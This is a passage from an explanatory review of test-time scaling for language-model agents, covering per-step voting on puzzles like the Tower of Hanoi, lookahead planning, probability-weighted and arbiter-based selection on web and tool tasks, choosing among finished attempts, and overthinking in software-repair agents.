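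But suppose the model's most common action is wrong at a random 2% of steps. At those steps, as in arithmetic, extra votes only make the wrong action more likely to win. A run of 100 steps has a 13% chance of avoiding such steps entirely, so success stays near 13% however many votes the program takes. If every attempt has to go through the same steps, a single step of this kind can make nearly all attempts fail.

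*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) derives a formula for samples whose errors are partly correlated. Suppose a single sample has an error rate of ε per step, and all the samples succeed or fail together on a share ρ of steps but are independent on the rest. With enough votes, the error rate per step falls to ρε but no lower. If ε is 1% and ρ is 10%, the limit is 0.1%, which allows a success rate of 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000.

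The calculation also assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't make another more likely at the next. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a simple task in which the model kept a running total. On each turn, it received a word, looked up the word's number in a list and added it to the total. Qwen3-32B, answering without a reasoning trace, was almost perfect on the first turn. A constant accuracy of 99% would have given it an even chance of reaching turn 69 without a mistake, but its success rate fell below 50% within 15 turns.

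This was partly because the model made more mistakes when its earlier ones were in the prompt. Reasoning models didn't show this effect, and they could do far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, without a reasoning trace, failed at four steps, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, managed over 100.

Mistakes also spread in more realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering, computer use and scientific research, one wrong step makes the next about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong.

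### A million moves without a mistake

The best-known success of voting on each step comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models writing out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

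Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt gives the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, which goes into the next prompt. Because the prompts don't include the history of earlier responses, the model can't be misled by a growing record of its own mistakes.

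The program samples responses until one candidate has k more votes than any other. Suppose the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one. The chance that the right answer wins is

P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and the chance of completing all s steps is this number to the power s. If p is 99%, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, and a lead of four gives 99%. If p is 99.9%, a lead of three is already enough for 99.9%.

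The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The total cost is roughly

cost ≈ c·s·k / (v(2p − 1))

where c is the price of one response and v is the share of responses that the program accepts. For a fixed p, the cost therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. Asking for several moves per call would be much more expensive, because long sequences rarely match exactly and the cost grows exponentially with their length.

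The researchers estimated p for several models on a random set of moves before choosing one. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors of the proprietary models, but they chose GPT-4.1 mini, which has no built-in reasoning, because it had the lowest projected cost. This saved thousands of dollars. In the sample responses, GPT-4.1 mini still works through each move in writing, so MAKER combines chain-of-thought with voting on each action.

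MAKER also discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Short responses were wrong about 0.1% of the time, while those over about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. Long responses were rare, so they hardly affected the average, but they often came from steps where the model was wrong repeatedly. When the program accepted long responses and repaired bad formatting, the first two votes were both wrong much more often than if errors had been independent, which would have led to no more than one or two such steps in the million.

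When a move needed a three-vote lead to be accepted, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, using more than three million model calls. One move, step 10,241, took 18 votes. In the wrong responses, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and mistook disk 14 for the top disk, so it illegally moved disk 13 onto disk 2. The wrong responses also disagreed about the resulting position, which split their votes between two candidates.

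The experiment was a single full run, with no comparison in which the model voted without writing out its reasoning. It shows that the combination can work, but not how much the reasoning contributed.

### Why the puzzle suits voting

The Tower of Hanoi is offline, like a chess puzzle, because no environment responds to the model's moves. The model knows all the rules, sees every disk, never encounters anything unexpected and works out each new position itself. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test reliability over many steps.

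The strategy also allows exactly one correct move at each step, so good answers can't split the vote. That may happen on web pages, where *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) found that sampling more candidates could lower success. Each call needs only the previous move and the current position, whereas an agent looking for a lost file also has to remember where it has searched.

Most importantly, the researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. In a smaller experiment on multiplication, they had GPT-4.1 mini decide how to break up each problem, with votes on both the breakdown and the solutions. It eventually solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is a step toward voting on plans, though the experiment covered only arithmetic.

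### One hard step is enough

The method can easily fail on a similar puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested it on Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers must swap sides in a row with one empty square. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, only a few hundred for the sizes they tested. They again supplied the strategy, used one call per move and required a lead of three votes. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

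| Model | Checkers per color | Moves | One sample per move | Voting | Voting with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 almost always solved the puzzle with 16 checkers per color but never with 15, so the number of moves can't be the main problem. It failed with 15 because it was wrong more than half the time at a few hard steps. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate didn't exceed 8% at any step.

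In most of its errors in Checkers Jumping, o4-mini chose a correct move but wrote down the wrong board. It tended to leave out a checker when copying a long block of red ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. An agent in a real environment would avoid this error, because the environment would supply the new state. It could still fail at any step where its most common choice of action was wrong.

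The hard steps mostly differed from model to model. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that combining models could therefore help, since other models might outvote one model's usual mistake.

Their own solution was to look ahead. If several samples of the next move all agree, the program accepts it. If they disagree, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the one before it. The program counts each sequence's choice for the disputed move as a vote until one candidate leads by three.

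A model can get a hard step right more often by starting a move or two earlier. On the hardest step with 15 checkers per color, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% one move earlier and 100% two moves earlier. For o4-mini with 13 checkers per color, removing the lookahead cut success from 76% to 28%, and using only sequences from the current position cut it to zero.

With this method, an attempt by o4-mini at that size used about 7 million tokens, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting. The method also relies on disagreement among samples to detect hard steps. With 17 checkers per color, GPT-5.2's samples often agreed on the wrong answer, and the researchers had to increase the number per step to 70.

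### Actions that look good but lead nowhere

In both puzzles, the prompt contained a strategy for finding the right move. An agent usually has to judge for itself which action is best, and it may choose an attractive one that leads to a dead end. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* argues that chain-of-thought is especially prone to this mistake because it is a "step-wise greedy policy", which picks whichever action looks best now without working out the consequences.

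The paper's main experiments used knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between people, places and things. To answer a question, an agent starts at one item and follows links to the answer, for instance from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The researchers made sure each graph contained a path to the answer, and the agent could see all the links available at each step.

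The researchers then identified traps among the possible first moves. A trap was a move that had one of the highest immediate scores but made the answer unreachable or much farther away than another available move did. Every method failed when they forced agents to start with a trap, but the methods performed equally well when they forced a correct start.

The table compares four ways of choosing links. "Single step" takes the link with the highest immediate score. Beam search keeps the eight paths with the best total scores so far. Lookahead follows each option for two steps before choosing. FLARE, the paper's own method, simulates several paths and uses their outcomes to revise its estimates of the first move. The last three columns give the percentage of correct answers on three question sets, averaged over four models and two agent designs.

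| Method | Traps chosen at first step (%) | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6 | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| Beam search | 71.9 | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 |
| Lookahead | 23.6 | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| FLARE | 17.8 | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

After a first mistake, the single-step agent reached the answer only 5.4% of the time, compared with 29.7% for FLARE. Beam search chose traps more often than the single-step agent but answered more questions correctly, so accuracy depends on more than avoiding traps.

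FLARE considers up to eight actions at each step and runs 16 simulations, each up to three steps deep. A language model scores each simulated path as a whole, and an action's value is the average score of the paths that include it. The agent takes only the best first step, then repeats the process from its new position, so it can still change course if a simulation was wrong about later steps.

The researchers didn't test voting on individual links. If the samples all used the same misleading score, they would all choose the same wrong link. The paper does list results for self-consistency on final answers, which scored higher than a single reasoning trace on CWQ (45.4% vs. 38.8%) and GrailQA (29.6% vs. 28.1%), but lower on WebQSP (61.1% vs. 62.2%). These figures aren't directly comparable with the table, because the voting method didn't search the graph step by step.

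### Three propositions and a train journey

The paper also proves three propositions about agents that choose by immediate scores. The traveller heading for the seaside town can illustrate them. At a junction, the train toward the coast looks better than the one going inland, but it ends at a station with no onward connection. The inland train meets an express to the town.

According to the first proposition, whenever a scoring rule ranks one action above another, there is some environment in which the higher-ranked action yields no reward and the other yields an arbitrarily large one. For example, a traveller who scores trains only by their direction will take the coastal train and be stranded.

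According to the second proposition, keeping more options open doesn't solve the problem. If the traveller shortlists the eight best-looking trains, the station could have nine coastal trains that all score higher than the inland one, so the right train wouldn't make the list.

The third is that looking one step past the immediate choice can be enough. A traveller who checks where each train connects will see the express and go inland. But the paper also proves that any fixed limit on looking ahead can fail if the important consequences come just after it, as when a traveller checks one connection and misses a problem at the next.

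All these results concern the worst case. They assume that the scores don't reliably reflect what happens later, and the proofs construct an environment where this causes failure. If the scores were based on the whole journey, the inland train would already score highest, so choosing the highest score would be the right policy.

### Can a reasoning trace look ahead?

Chain-of-thought is not necessarily greedy, because a reasoning trace could produce such a score. For example, a model can write that the coastal train has no connection, reject it and choose the inland one. The program would receive only one action, but the choice would take later steps into account.

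The graph experiments don't settle whether chain-of-thought is greedy in practice. The single-step agent represents chain-of-thought, but its rule is to take the link with the best immediate score. The researchers didn't compare it with an agent that wrote a long trace about where each link might lead. They also used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models, which have no built-in reasoning.

Their results in ALFWorld, the household game, give the objection some support. ReAct succeeded on 61.3% of tasks, and ReAct with FLARE on 77.8%. An agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without a separate search program.

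*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) also found signs of simulation in block-stacking puzzles. Summaries of Gemini's traces listed the blocks it had to remove to reach another, and the number of reasoning tokens grew in proportion to the number of logical steps. We would expect this if the model were working through the moves in order, although a summary can't show exactly how it chose them.

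But a model may write about future moves without using them to choose its next one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied this in four-in-a-row, a board game similar to tic-tac-toe. They collected 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models and used GPT-5 to list the moves and replies considered in each trace. They tried to predict the models' choices from these lists.

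For every model they analyzed, a formula based only on the board immediately after each possible move predicted the model's choice better than one based on the whole search. The first formula alone was correct on 1,236 turns, and the second alone on 512.

The researchers also edited traces from three models and had each model choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the choice on 32%, 39% and 60% of turns. When they put back only the paragraphs about the move's immediate consequences, the choice changed on fewer than 5% of turns. Restoring the deeper analysis as well made almost no difference. This test may understate the value of looking ahead, because a paragraph about an immediate consequence can contain a conclusion that the model reached by looking further ahead.

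Reasoning still helped the models play. Models that considered more moves tended to win more often, and GPT-OSS-120B won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium effort. The benefit seems to have come from comparing more options rather than following each one further. The evidence covers only one game and only models whose full traces are available, which excludes the leading proprietary models.

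A plan in a trace can even rest on a false description of the situation. In an example from *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a model playing a three-by-three board game wrote an explicit plan to force a win and chose the best move, but got the contents of the board wrong. The written plan may not have determined the move.

Looking ahead also becomes harder as a problem grows. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, the player can't pull a box back out of a corner. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on puzzles that an early push could make unsolvable, without showing it the results of its moves along the way. It solved 74% of those with two boxes, 42% with three and 19% with four.

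## Web and tool-use tasks: voting on single actions and on whole attempts

An agent that shops online or types commands usually has several good options at each step, unlike a player of the Tower of Hanoi, and it can word each option in several ways. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents*, tried self-consistency on three tasks of this kind and found that it barely helped. They got better results by replacing the vote count with the model's own probabilities.

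### When good actions don't match

One of the tasks was to carry out a user's request in Bash, a language of typed commands for operating a computer. The commands "ls -ltr" and "ls -trl" do the same thing, but a vote that counts only exact matches treats them as different answers. With five samples per request, the vote produced no majority command 86% of the time.

The other two tasks were WebShop and ALFWorld, the simulated shop and household. The researchers took the vote at a different point in each task:

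- In Bash, the model wrote ten complete commands for each request, and the program ran only the chosen one. The model never saw any output, so this test was offline.
- In WebShop, the agent browsed the shop ten times and put a product in its cart each time. The program counted the votes for each product's ID number. One more run then chose options such as color and bought the winning product.
- In ALFWorld, the program sampled ten actions at every step and executed the most common one, ignoring any thoughts the model had written before them.

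Their alternative, soft self-consistency, needs no two samples to match. It gives each sampled action y a score based on the probabilities of its n tokens, and picks the action with the highest score:

score(y) = (1/n) Σᵢ P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt. This version averages the token probabilities, and the researchers used it for Bash and ALFWorld. For WebShop they used the lowest token probability, because a purchase depends on a whole series of choices. If one candidate has token probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.65, and another has 0.8 three times, the average favors the first (0.85 against 0.80), while the minimum favors the second (0.80 against 0.65).

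The table gives success rates in percent for CodeLlama-34B, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Samples | Bash | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1 | 27.1 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Majority vote | 10 | 28.7 | 18.0 | 20.5 |
| Probability score | 5 | 28.2 | 24.0 | 22.7 |
| Probability score | 10 | 30.0 | 24.6 | 25.2 |

Voting added no more than two points on any task. With the same ten samples, the probability score beat voting by 1.3 points in Bash, 6.6 in WebShop and 4.7 in ALFWorld. These are small tests. WebShop had only 50 requests, so a 6.6-point gap is about three purchases, and ALFWorld had 134 games, so a 4.7-point gap is about six games. When the researchers varied the number of samples in ALFWorld, they used a smaller model and only 30 games.

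The WebShop comparison also favors the probability score because that score could rank complete purchases, whereas the vote could cover only the product. After the vote, a single run picked the options, often leaving them at their defaults. For a customer who wanted natural-looking hair extensions, the score could rank an attempt that selected brown above one that kept the default pink.

Probabilities had added almost nothing to the vote in arithmetic, but in these tasks there was often little agreement to count. They have to be token probabilities, though. When CodeLlama stated its confidence in words instead, success in Bash fell from 30.0% to 27.6%. Some companies don't reveal their models' token probabilities, but using a small open model to score GPT-4's outputs raised success in WebShop by up to 4 points over voting.

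### More votes and fewer successes

*Soft Self-Consistency* handles mismatched wording by dropping voting. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* keeps the vote but merges equivalent actions before counting. Its agent runs on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. At each step, the agent reads a simplified version of the web page's code, reasons in writing, and chooses one of eight kinds of action, such as clicking a button, typing text or scrolling.

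The program samples N candidate actions, and a language model groups those that mean the same thing, such as the final answers "N/A" and "Not found". If n(a) of the candidates belong to group a, its share of the vote is

p(a) = n(a) / N

and the program executes the action with the largest share.

The researchers tested this on two main sets of tasks. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks, which usually take 8 to 12 steps, and a program checks the results. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 real websites. The tasks take 17 steps on average, and a language model judges whether the agent succeeded.

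| Samples per step | WebArena-Lite, success (%) | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web, success (%) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8 | 96,000 | 22.6 | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4 | 460,000 | 20.2 | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2 | 920,000 | 17.9 | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0 | 1.8 million | 15.1 | 3.6 million |

On WebArena-Lite, most of the improvement came from the first five samples. Going from one sample to 20 raised the success rate by 4.2 points, or about seven tasks, and used 19 times as many tokens. On Online-Mind2Web, the success rate fell with each increase in samples, and the agent solved about 22 fewer tasks with 20 samples than with one. The researchers ran each setting only once on these tasks, but the decline was steady, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it.

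They suggest that votes were likely split among similar actions with different wording. But the merging step should already have prevented much of this. In a separate test on GoBrowse, a set of easier web tasks, merging raised success from 83.3% to 84.5% with eight samples and from 81.8% to 82.1% with 16. Even after merging, 16 samples did slightly worse than a single sample, which scored 83.3%.

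Votes for equivalent actions may still be split after merging. The model that groups the actions compares only typed text, searches and final answers, and only when they involve the same part of the page. If two links lead to the same place, the votes for them stay separate. The agent's most common action on an unfamiliar website may also often be wrong, and more votes can't fix that. Voting could also keep a stuck agent from trying something unusual, as it can in slot-machine problems. We can't tell from the experiment which of these explanations apply.

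### A second opinion when the votes disagree

The researchers then replaced the count with an arbiter, an extra call to the same model. The arbiter reads the page, the earlier actions and the merged candidates, and picks one candidate. With five samples per step, this raised success from 20.2% to 27.4% on Online-Mind2Web, but only from 42.4% to 42.8% on WebArena-Lite.

The arbiter sometimes overruled a correct vote. In one task, the agent had to find the meat substitutes in an online grocery store. Nine of the ten sampled actions were to scroll down, which would have brought the right category into view. The arbiter picked the tenth, a click on "Pantry Staples", and the attempt failed.

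To decide when to call the arbiter, the researchers measured how much the votes disagreed. One measure is entropy, H, with the same formula as in the ALFWorld experiments but applied to the vote shares. The other is the margin between the two most popular actions:

Δ = p(most popular) − p(second most popular)

In the grocery example, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, so the margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With natural logarithms, the entropy is −0.9 × log 0.9 − 0.1 × log 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230, or about 0.33. If the ten votes had split four, three and three, the margin would have been 0.1 and the entropy 1.09.

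The paper's method, CATTS, compares an uncertainty score U, which is either H or 1 − Δ, with a threshold τ. If U is no higher than τ, the program executes the most popular action. Otherwise it calls the arbiter. The paper recommends a default threshold of 0.5. The grocery vote is below that on both measures (0.33 and 0.2), so the agent would have scrolled down.

The table gives success rates in percent with five samples per step. The CATTS rows use the best threshold for each set of tasks.

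| Method | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.4 | 20.2 |
| Arbiter at every step | 42.8 | 27.4 |
| CATTS with entropy | 45.5 | 32.0 |
| CATTS with margin | 47.9 | 30.0 |

The best result on WebArena-Lite used 405,000 tokens per task, 12% fewer than plain voting but about four times as many as a single sample. On Online-Mind2Web, the best result used more than five times as many tokens as a single sample.

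These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried seven thresholds on the same tasks used for the final results. On WebArena-Lite, the average over all seven margin thresholds was 45.6%, still about 3 points better than voting. The 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web is less certain because it comes from a single run with a tuned threshold. In a later check with ten samples per step, choosing the entropy threshold on a random tenth of the tasks lowered the score by only about one point on average, although the final score still included those tasks.

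In 495 runs where the arbiter decided every step, the success rate was 46.9% when it never overruled a vote with a margin above 0.7, and 35.0% when it did so at least once. Overruling may not have caused the whole difference, because long, difficult attempts offer more chances to overrule a vote and are also more likely to fail.

CATTS also outperformed voting with other models, by varying margins. On WebArena-Lite, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 34.5% of the time with either one sample or a vote among five, and up to 40.6% of the time with CATTS. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best CATTS result was 44.0%, compared with 42.2% for voting.

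### Letting a stronger model choose

An arbiter can also be a better model than the agent. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one model propose several commands at each turn and a stronger one pick the command most likely to make progress. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 long command-line tasks, and tried each task four times. The table gives success rates in percent, and the last two columns average the results from two models that picked the commands.

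| Proposing model | One candidate | Four candidates | Eight candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3 | 77.9 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5 | 52.8 | 55.2 |

With two candidates, the results were very similar to those with one. An agent with four or eight candidates used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent, despite needing 40% to 50% fewer turns.

The stronger model tended to choose commands that edited files or ran tests over those that only read files, and it avoided commands that had already failed. On 36 of the harder tasks, another model judged that K2-Horizon had got stuck in a loop in 24% of its ordinary attempts, but in only 10% when there were four candidates to choose from. A majority vote would often have chosen a failed command again, since an agent in a loop is likely to keep proposing it.

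Some of this improvement must come from the stronger model's knowledge. Kimi-K3, one of the two models that did the choosing, scores about 88% on these tasks by itself in public tests with different agent software, well above every result in the table. Bhandari and colleagues didn't compare their method with majority voting or with a model choosing among its own candidates. They describe their method as closer to a thought experiment than a practical approach because of its cost.

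### Voting on finished attempts

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested attempt-level voting on General AgentBench, a collection of 496 tasks from seven existing tests. The tasks cover web search, coding, mathematical reasoning over long documents, and tool use such as customer service. In every task, the agent has access to all 301 tools and must work out which are relevant.

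The researchers ran five models up to four times on each task and measured pass@K, the share of tasks on which at least one of K attempts succeeds. No method of choosing among the attempts could score higher. They compared this limit with the results of two practical methods. In majority voting, a language model groups answers that mean the same thing and returns one from the largest group. In pairwise comparison, the model compares two attempts, keeps the better one, and compares it with the next until one is left.

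The table gives scores in percent, averaged over the five models.

| Type of task | One attempt | At least one of four succeeds | Majority vote among four | Pairwise choice among four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 19.1 | 29.7 | 25.1 | 24.2 |
| Reasoning | 38.0 | 58.7 | 50.1 | 42.7 |
| Coding | 16.8 | 30.0 | – | 25.2 |
| Tool use | 52.3 | 66.4 | – | 52.2 |

The chance of at least one success rose by about half, from 19.1% with one attempt to 29.7% with four. If every search task had a 19.1% chance of success on each attempt and failures were independent, at least one of four attempts would succeed 57% of the time. An agent that fails a search task once will therefore usually fail it again.

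Voting captured a little more than half of the possible improvement in both search and reasoning. The reasoning tasks are offline, since the documents contain everything the model needs and it has no useful tools to call. Search is online but, like reasoning, it ends in an answer that a program can compare with others. Pairwise comparison worked well in coding, captured much less of the possible improvement in reasoning, and gave no benefit in tool use.

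The table has dashes because Li and colleagues used a different method for coding and tool use. Their "majority vote" for coding checks whether most attempts passed the hidden tests, which nobody would know in ordinary use. For tool use, it relies on the true results in a similar way. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a cleaner design for software repair. The researchers generate and save eight solutions per task, give every selection method the same eight, and use the hidden tests only for the final score.

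The researchers also had GPT-5 judge whether each attempt was correct, and report that it generally did worse than the models judging their own work. But under their scoring, GPT-5 is penalized for rejecting a correct attempt even when there is no other attempt to choose. With a single attempt per search task, DeepSeek-R1 was right 20.1% of the time, while the score with GPT-5 as judge was 7.0%. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-5 would choose the best of several attempts.

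### Working longer instead of starting again

The same computation could also go into one longer attempt. Li and colleagues tested this by telling the agent to keep working whenever it tried to stop, until its context reached a set length. They started a new attempt for each length.

On search tasks, Qwen3-235B scored 5.1% with 64,000 tokens of context, 20.1% with 112,000, and 18.1% with 128,000. On tool-use tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 48.9% with 64,000 tokens to 30.3% with 128,000. Models often failed tasks that they had solved at a lower context limit, both because the longer history interfered with earlier correct reasoning and because each new attempt could take a different path.

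To locate the plateau, the researchers compared results on the same tasks at neighboring lengths and calculated a cautious estimate of the gain:

lower bound = average gain − 1.645 × standard error

They count a longer context as useful only if this number is above zero. For Qwen3-235B on search tasks, it was positive for each increase up to 112,000 tokens, then fell to −4.5 percentage points at the next increase. The standard error includes a small correction because the test uses a sample of a larger set of tasks.

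The pattern was similar when the agent summarized its progress or received feedback from GPT-5, although the feedback raised most scores. However, forcing an agent to continue may be a harsh test, because an agent that has already found the right answer can't improve on it and might replace it with a wrong one.

A mixture of the two approaches may work best. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave coding agents 100 million tokens for a shape-packing puzzle. Three separate sessions beat one long session by 264 points on the Elo scale, a rating system best known from chess, and beat ten short sessions by 355. A program can measure how good a packing is, so choosing the best one was easy. This was a single task, and the best number of sessions could easily differ on another.

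### Short answers are easy to count

Later experiments confirm that voting on whole attempts works for search agents. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) reports that, on questions about a large collection of documents, the most common answer from four runs was more accurate than a single run on average. Less accurate agents gained more, probably because their answers varied more from run to run. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the benefit isn't limited to small or old models.

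Information from the search itself can improve the vote. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) gives more weight to an attempt when what the agent wrote closely matches a document it retrieved. With four attempts, this method scored 65.9% on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions. Weighting by the model's token probabilities needed eight attempts to reach 65.7%. *TRACE* (2026) instead trains a small model to choose among finished attempts. It averaged 78.6% on long search tasks, 3.1 points more than majority voting.

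These gains are modest because ordinary voting already works fairly well when answers are short. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that voting doesn't work for a long report or a question with several answers. A common alternative in those cases is to have a model write a new answer from all the finished ones, but this discards the evidence that each attempt collected.

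### Patches that a program can run

Developers use voting to choose between software patches (sets of changes to a program's code), even though two patches that fix the same fault can look very different. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes how a system called Agentless standardizes the formatting of its patches, then submits one from the largest group of matching patches. The survey warns that such a vote ignores what the patches do and favors whatever the model is biased toward. *EGSS* (2026) calls the resulting failures "consensus errors", where several attempts reach the same plausible but incorrect fix.

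Some systems described as voting don't count votes. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), the Augment Agent gave OpenAI's o1 model a list of candidate patches and asked it to pick the majority solution. Another system, SWE-RL, groups patches by which tests they pass and then votes within the best group. This partly solves the problem of matching patches, because two patches with different code can be in the same group if they pass the same tests.

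A system can also use tests to rank the patches directly. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares this with voting on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. For each problem, its system writes 40 tests meant to reproduce the reported fault. It ranks the patches first by how many of the project's existing tests they pass and then by a selection of the new ones, using a vote only to break ties. Ranking by tests did better than majority voting alone, which levelled off at around 39% to 40% as the number of patches grew.

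*SWE-Master* (2026) gets a similar benefit without running the code. A second model reads the patch and the relevant tests and predicts what would happen if the tests were run. As the number of patches grew, the success rate stayed close to the share of problems with at least one correct patch, so the system nearly always picked a correct patch when there was one. *SWE-Replay* (2026) attributes the success of repeated sampling in software to feedback from running code. The agents in General AgentBench had no such check for most of their tasks, which may be why choosing among attempts was so much harder there.

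Passing the tests doesn't guarantee a correct patch, though. According to the survey, the tests don't cover everything, so a patch can pass them all and still behave differently from the developers' own fix.

### Comparing attempts on a desktop

Choosing can also succeed when there are no tests to run. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used 361 tasks from OSWorld, in which an agent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The tasks included office work and changes to system settings.

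The method first turns each attempt into a short account of what the agent did. A model compares the screen before and after each action, with a close-up of where the agent clicked, and writes down what changed. This can reveal, for example, that a click on "Save" had no effect even though the agent believed it had saved the file. Another model then reads all the accounts together and picks the best attempt.

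GPT-5 succeeded on 62.6% of tasks with one attempt and 69.9% when the method chose among ten. When the method chose among five attempts each from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the figure was 72.6%, about the same as the human score of 72.4%. On 159 tasks, some of GPT-5's ten attempts succeeded and others failed, and the method chose a successful one for 78.4% of them. The researchers checked its apparent mistakes by hand and found that many of the chosen attempts were correct, which raised its success rate on these tasks to 92.8%.

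Evaluating all the attempts together was important. With ten attempts by GPT-5 Mini, an existing method that scores each attempt separately reached 50.4%, barely above the 49.8% for a single attempt. The new method reached 60.2%. It selects by judgment rather than by vote, so it can choose a successful attempt even if the other nine failed in the same way.

Repeated attempts were worthwhile only when the limit on total steps was large enough. At small limits, a single agent did best, because dividing the steps among several agents left each with too few to finish. The attempts also make up most of the cost. Each GPT-5 attempt cost 72 cents on average, while the final comparison of ten attempts cost about 3 cents.

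### Attempts that leave something behind

All of these methods need several attempts from the same starting point. A software agent can work on a fresh copy of the code each time, and OSWorld runs on virtual computers that a program can copy and reset. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues acknowledge that several attempts on a user's own desktop could interfere with one another. Separate virtual computers don't fully solve the problem, because the agents may still share an email account, cloud storage or a shopping cart. If ten attempts each send an email, all ten emails go out, whichever attempt is chosen afterwards.

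Running the attempts one after another doesn't help unless the program can undo the effects of each. Customer-service tests avoid this problem by using a simulated customer, who can start the same conversation over. A real customer would remember the earlier attempts and might already have received a refund from one of them.

Action-level selection needs no restarts because the agent executes only the chosen action. Bhandari and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer it for agents on a user's own machine. But the agent has to choose before seeing what any of the actions would do.

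In some tasks, the agent can repeat only the part that does no lasting harm. In the WebShop experiment, the agent filled its cart ten times, and the program counted the votes before buying anything.

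## Software repair and timed tasks: when thinking takes the place of acting

Writing a reasoning trace takes computation on any task. An agent also learns nothing new from its environment while it writes, and a dynamic environment keeps changing in the meantime. Neither drawback applies to a word problem. For an agent, the value of a trace depends on what else it could have done with the same tokens or minutes.

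### A score for overthinking

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied agents that fix bugs in real software. They define overthinking as relying too heavily on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. For example, an agent might guess what a failing test would show and build on that guess instead of running the test.

The researchers looked for three patterns. In "analysis paralysis", the agent keeps planning and hardly acts. In "rogue actions", it responds to an error by issuing several actions at once instead of waiting for the result of each. In "premature disengagement", it stops work because of its own unchecked predictions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each trajectory from 0 to 10 without being told whether the repair had worked. Four experts scored 20 trajectories by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with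 Claude's.

The researchers scored 3,908 trajectories from 19 models on SWE-bench Verified. Reasoning models had an average score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for the others. Each extra point was associated with a fault-repair rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 16 percentage points lower among the others.

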